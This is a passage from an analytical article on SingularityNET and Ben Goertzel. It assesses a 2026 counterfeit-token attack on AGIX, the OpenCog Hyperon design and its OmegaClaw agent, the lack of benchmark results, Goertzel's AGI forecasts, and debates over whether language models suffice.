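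On either count, the attacker created more AGIX than the 243 million in circulation in mid-2026. PeckShield valued the attacker's remaining 198 million AGIX at $14.4 million, or about 7.3 cents each, which was roughly the price before the attack. Nobody could have sold them for that much, because only a few thousand dollars' worth of AGIX normally traded each day. CoinMarketCap recorded a low of $0.0006841 that day, 99% below the price a week earlier. People who had not converted their AGIX to FET were hurt most, since FET fell by only about 5%.

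The attack is good evidence that control over the supply of AGIX was centralized. The counterfeit tokens counted as real on the blockchain because the signatures were valid, so the number of AGIX in existence depended on how well one organization protected its systems. Bitquery warned that most of the signing keys had not been changed after the attack. Other crypto projects have similar weaknesses. In the same month, Rekt reported that attackers had created unbacked tokens at Nomic and Liquid Network. But the failure is more embarrassing for SingularityNET than for a project that promised only a convenient way to move tokens, because SingularityNET had presented decentralization as its main difference from the big technology companies.

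Neither Toon nor White quotes a response from SingularityNET. Neither gives evidence that anyone there took part in the theft, and its staff seem to have been among the victims. The attack also doesn't show whether SingularityNET's research is good, since careless handling of keys doesn't affect whether an AI design works.

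## Research output compared with public claims

Goertzel hopes that OpenCog Hyperon, a rebuilt version of the OpenCog design, will lead to AGI. The original OpenCog ran a little of Sophia's dialogue. Many of the papers and much of the code are public, so outsiders can see what the group has made, but it is harder to find out how well any of it performs.

### How Hyperon works

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, stores what it has learned in the numerical weights of a neural network. Hyperon stores knowledge in the Atomspace, a collection of nodes and links whose links can connect other links as well as nodes. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes several programs that work on the Atomspace at once and read what the others have written there. One reasons logically from uncertain facts. Another runs an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to candidate programs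 and keeps those that score best. Language models can be attached as extra stores for the other programs to query.

Developers write these programs in MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) presents MeTTa as both a programming language for people and the system's internal language. MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace and work by rewriting parts of it, according to *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023). A program can therefore change itself or another program the same way it changes a stored fact.

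Suppose an email assistant built like this has to decide whether a supplier's message needs an answer within a week. A language model has labeled past messages, and the Atomspace holds four facts drawn from the labels (the numbers are invented). Invoices make up 80% of this supplier's messages but 20% of all messages. Of all invoices, 90% need an answer within a week, compared with 30% of all messages. Nobody has recorded how often this supplier's messages need an answer that soon, so the reasoning program, Probabilistic Logic Networks, has to work it out.

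It starts with messages that are not invoices. Invoices needing an answer are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all messages, which leaves 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 for everything else. Since everything else is 80% of messages, the share of non-invoices that need an answer is:

0.12 ÷ 0.8 = 0.15

The program then combines the two cases for this supplier:

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.75

It writes the 75% estimate into the Atomspace as a new link. The calculation assumes that this supplier's invoices and other messages are like anyone else's. If the estimate is poor, the evolutionary search can try other rules, perhaps one that also uses the amount due, and test each against old messages.

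A spreadsheet could do this arithmetic. The hard part for a general system is choosing which facts to combine, because a store with millions of links allows far more inferences than any computer can make, and most of them are useless. Hyperon has an attention system for this. Evidence that it selects useful facts from a large store would matter much more than evidence that the arithmetic is correct.

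### What outsiders can inspect

The papers mostly set out designs and formal definitions. One of the more recent, Goertzel's *OpenCog Hyperon* (2025), has the same main title as the 2023 paper and is eleven pages long. It appeared in the proceedings of AGI-25, the 2025 Artificial General Intelligence conference. Goertzel has led the conference since 2006, and it gave researchers a place to discuss AGI long before large companies took up the subject. But because he leads it, acceptance there is a weaker outside check on a Hyperon paper than acceptance elsewhere would be.

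Anyone can also read and run the code. SecurityBrief Asia described the launch of the Hyperon framework as a release for experimentation, with improved versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa. SingularityNET pays outside developers from tokens it set aside at the ICO, but these grants are weak evidence of the quality of the work.

The AI-DSL, or AI domain-specific language, is the project closest to the original idea of a market growing into AGI. Before a program can subcontract a job, it must find a suitable service and check that the two will work together. *An AI Domain Specific Language*, a Project Catalyst funding proposal from a team with three doctoral AI researchers, describes software that would find and connect marketplace services to solve a problem written down by the user. The method relies on precise descriptions of the services. If a translation service is described as taking French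 and returning English, a checker can reject any plan that sends it German.

The team's code repository, *ai-dsl*, records the project's progress. By May 2021 the researchers had formalized what they called "trivial properties" of services, including some that did simple arithmetic. By October 2022 they had written three standard machine learning algorithms in Idris, a language that can check proofs about programs, and proved a property of each. They accurately describe the work as "mostly exploratory", and in 2025 the repository still listed no releases. The component needed to turn a list of services into a self-organizing network was therefore still a prototype more than seven years after the token sale.

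### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hyperon's most visible recent product is OmegaClaw, an AI agent that can hold a conversation, use tools and modify its own code. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first thing from the Hyperon project that an average person can easily chat with. Its basic design comes from OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model in a loop to carry out tasks. Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, rebuilt that design in MeTTa and connected it to the Atomspace. The main loop is only about 200 lines long, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from Fetch.ai.

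In the 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw's main gain was memory. He said it remembers its users, what it has done and why, whereas OpenClaw is basically a language model in a loop. He named a task, remembering over time, and a system for comparison, but gave no numbers. He said that the combination gave more than the sum of its parts, "at least subjectively", and that this would not necessarily show up on benchmarks yet.

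The other result he stressed was infrastructure. He told Shapira that his team had spent three years making Hyperon run at scale and that it "now basically works", so the researchers can start moving decades of prototypes onto it. That may be valuable engineering, but it is preparation for an AGI result. Neither Hyperon nor OmegaClaw appears to have a published score on any widely used benchmark.

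Goertzel argued in defence that ChatGPT did not lead the benchmarks when it came out either. But he also said it ranked second or third on many of them, and outsiders could check those rankings.

He was more critical of his own side in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post about using AI agents to help build their successors. The plan is to add one mechanism at a time to a group of OmegaClaw agents, measure the effect and keep what helps. While working out the details with colleagues, he noticed that "we don't yet actually have that battery of cognitive tasks" to measure it with. They have since designed one, whose environments include a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory.

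The experiment is carefully designed to show whether two mechanisms help each other. The researchers would test the agents with neither mechanism, with each alone and with both. If memory alone adds 5 points, reasoning alone adds 5 and the two together add 20, then 10 points come from the combination. Ordinary specialist programs would attempt the same tasks, to show whether a task is too easy or has a shortcut. Goertzel's list of what would not count as progress includes "one impressive demonstration" and a gain that disappears when the conditions change slightly. The evidence so far for OmegaClaw does not count as progress by that standard.

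He avoids standard benchmarks because developers learn to game them. That worry is reasonable, but private tests make it harder to compare Hyperon with other systems. A simple first step would be to give OmegaClaw and OpenClaw the same language model and the same long series of tasks. OmegaClaw gets much of its ability from the language model, so only the difference between their results would measure what Hyperon adds.

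The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) provides a ready-made list of outside tests. It responds to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who thought so too. Info-Tech Research Group confirms that Goertzel heads the society, so he has an interest in whether a rival has reached AGI first. However, most of the tests in the report were other people's ideas, and it gives Astra's scores in full.

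The society says there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and compares Astra with many proposed ones. These include Turing's imitation game, tests of whether a machine could do paid human jobs, and ten tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system should complete at least eight. Nobody has tried Astra on all of these tests, so missing results for Hyperon should not be counted as failures. Some of the tests would also be hard to apply to any software without a body. But OmegaClaw is an agent that uses tools, and its developers could try it on GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants, or on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores on the test and its predecessors, has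 entries from October and November 2026 for models from smaller companies such as Inception and Reflection, but none for Hyperon.

### Forecasts, hardware and "superintelligence"

Goertzel's public forecasts are much bolder than these results. Shapira reminded him of a 2007 talk in which he seemed to predict AGI within ten years. Goertzel replied that the title had been "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that the world had not tried. This is a fair answer because the condition was there from the start, but the condition also makes the forecast nearly impossible to prove wrong.

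In November 2017, Goertzel gave The Verge a timeline of five to ten years, which ends in late 2027. In early 2024 he said that human-level AI could arrive within three to eight years, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. Al-Sibai reported in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* that Goertzel thought 2029 or 2030 more likely than 2027. The NESS (2024), a skeptics' society, published a response calling his forecast far too optimistic, though its writer claimed no expertise. Two years later Goertzel still favored 2029. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a 2026 post seeking partners for a new organization, he said that AGI was possible in 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48.

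None of the dates in Goertzel's unconditional forecasts has passed, and his central date has barely moved since 2024. Many people in AI now expect AGI around then, so the dates alone are poor evidence of hype. But if OpenAI or Google built AGI in 2029, his date would be right even if Hyperon had contributed nothing. He makes stronger claims about his own project. He told Shapira, "I think I can get there before these guys anyway", meaning the big technology companies and the Chinese government. Hyperon's published results do not support that claim.

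Data Center Dynamics reported in 2024 that SingularityNET was investing $53 million, half of it in a first phase that would include what the company called the first modular supercomputer for decentralized AGI research. The company did not share precise details of the deployment. In Live Science's *New supercomputing network could lead to AGI, scientists hope*, company representatives said the first machine would start to come online that September and work would finish by early 2025, depending on suppliers. Digital Trends reported that the public would then buy access with tokens.

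That deadline has passed, but these reports all came before it, so they cannot show whether the machines arrived or how much research used them. A record of when the machines started running and what they ran would answer both questions. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that his projects needed "a lot more compute", so whatever SingularityNET had installed by then was not enough for his plans.

Goertzel's software promises are more recent. In the same interview, he said that OmegaClaw's first official developer version was about three weeks away and that a polished version would follow around the end of the summer. According to him, people were already building on OmegaClaw by the AGI-26 conference. He also expected to launch the alliance's blockchain, which will use MeTTa for its smart contracts, around the end of 2026. After the conference, the blockchain was still on a developer network,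 with a public test network to come before the launch.

The word "superintelligence" is harder to defend. The alliance has had it in its name since 2024, when no member had produced even a human-level system. When Shapira joked that the token had already gone from AGI to ASI (artificial superintelligence), Goertzel agreed. "Hype goes faster than technology," he said, adding that a token called ASI is easier to build than the real thing. He plainly knew how large the gap was between the name and the technology. Token buyers may reasonably take the name as a hint about what the sellers have, though it could also be read as an ambition, like "AGI" in the original ticker.

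### The argument over method

Whether Hyperon is the right way to build AGI is a separate question from how much its developers have produced. Detailed assessments of the design by named machine learning researchers outside Goertzel's circle are hard to find. LeCun's attacks in 2018 were about how Sophia was presented. The scarcity of assessments doesn't show whether the design is sound. Researchers may have found Hyperon unpromising, or they may never have looked at it, since they have little reason to study a system that has no scores to compare with their own.

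The best-known argument against this kind of design is a general one that predates Hyperon, from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that methods which make good use of growing computer power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in people's ideas about how thinking works. Hyperon builds in many such ideas, including its logic and its attention system, but it also learns and searches, so Sutton's argument does not simply rule it out.

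Goertzel told Shapira that scale matters but that "you can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems". He pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose leaked source had about 600,000 lines of conventional software around the language model. That is good evidence that a model needs other software to be most useful, but it also suggests that the large companies can add what they need without adopting anything like Hyperon.

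Goertzel also says that a design like his needs long groundwork because it has many parts and the big gain comes only when they all work together. In the OpenBGI post, he gives this as a reason companies seeking quick returns avoid such work. Neural networks were unfashionable for years before they succeeded, so a long wait does not show that a method is bad. But they were producing measurable results on small problems long before that success. LeCun's networks, for example, were reading handwritten checks in the 1990s.

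Describing the work as groundwork could also excuse any amount of delay, since someone can always say that the last part is missing. Goertzel partly rules out this excuse by arguing that each worthwhile part should improve some measurable ability when it is added, even if intelligence emerges suddenly from the whole. If so, his group should be able to show such improvements now, after decades of prototypes.

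### Are language models enough?

When people compare Hyperon unfavorably with ChatGPT, Goertzel mainly replies that language models alone will not become AGI. In TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, he called them "vastly inferior to a one year old human child" in basic aspects of open-ended thought. He told Shapira that they are bad at checking their reasoning against reality, have poor memories and recombine their training data in a shallow way. He also said that their weights are frozen after training, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works.

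The complaint about creativity has become less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, work that is hard to dismiss as shallow recombination. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI has also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and verify it.

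Goertzel also argued in the OpenBGI post that scaling had hit diminishing returns, with ten times the computing power bringing roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks, and that the gains were not in the kinds of generalization AGI researchers care about. Benchmark scores do not show how much computing power went into a model, so they cannot test the first claim, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an agent in that test has to explore, work out how its surroundings behave, set its own goals and plan. Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. By November, its successor GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%.

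His point about memory has held up better. Astra scored much higher when the set-up preserved its earlier reasoning, which shows how much performance can depend on what a system remembers. But OpenAI got that gain by keeping the model's own reasoning, without a symbolic store like the Atomspace. The objection to frozen weights is also still fair, since ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether a system can go on learning for months without losing old skills.

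ARC Prize does not regard its test as proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test. Astra did less well on other tests, scoring 72.6% on computer use and 41.4% on automation. Goertzel may therefore still be right that language models need something more. However, he accepts that the leading companies already combine them with memory and other software. It is still unclear whether the missing parts have to resemble Hyperon's.

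LeCun and Marcus also doubt that language models will lead to AGI, but that does not mean they support Hyperon. LeCun favors a different kind of neural network, while Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbols, which is closer to Goertzel's view. Evidence against language models would support all three views about equally, so only results from Hyperon can show that Goertzel's alternative is better than the other two.

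### Who else would pay?

Goertzel defends the token as a way to pay for work that large companies and ordinary investors would not fund. This was plausible in 2017, when few investors would have backed an unusual AGI design with no product. The tokens set aside at the ICO could pay developers without venture capital. But he told Shapira that these tokens reward people who build code that runs on the platform. That may include useful tools and services that do nothing for AGI, so the size of the fund is not a measure of how much research it paid for.

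The argument has also weakened as money for AI has spread. In the OpenBGI post, Goertzel himself mentions the Astera Institute, which has committed more than $1 billion to AGI research and whose mission statement, he says, reads almost like a paraphrase of his group's old arguments. He is now also looking for conventional investors. OpenBGI will have a nonprofit foundation to hold the research code and a commercial arm to sell products, and it will use SingularityNET's tokens "where needed".
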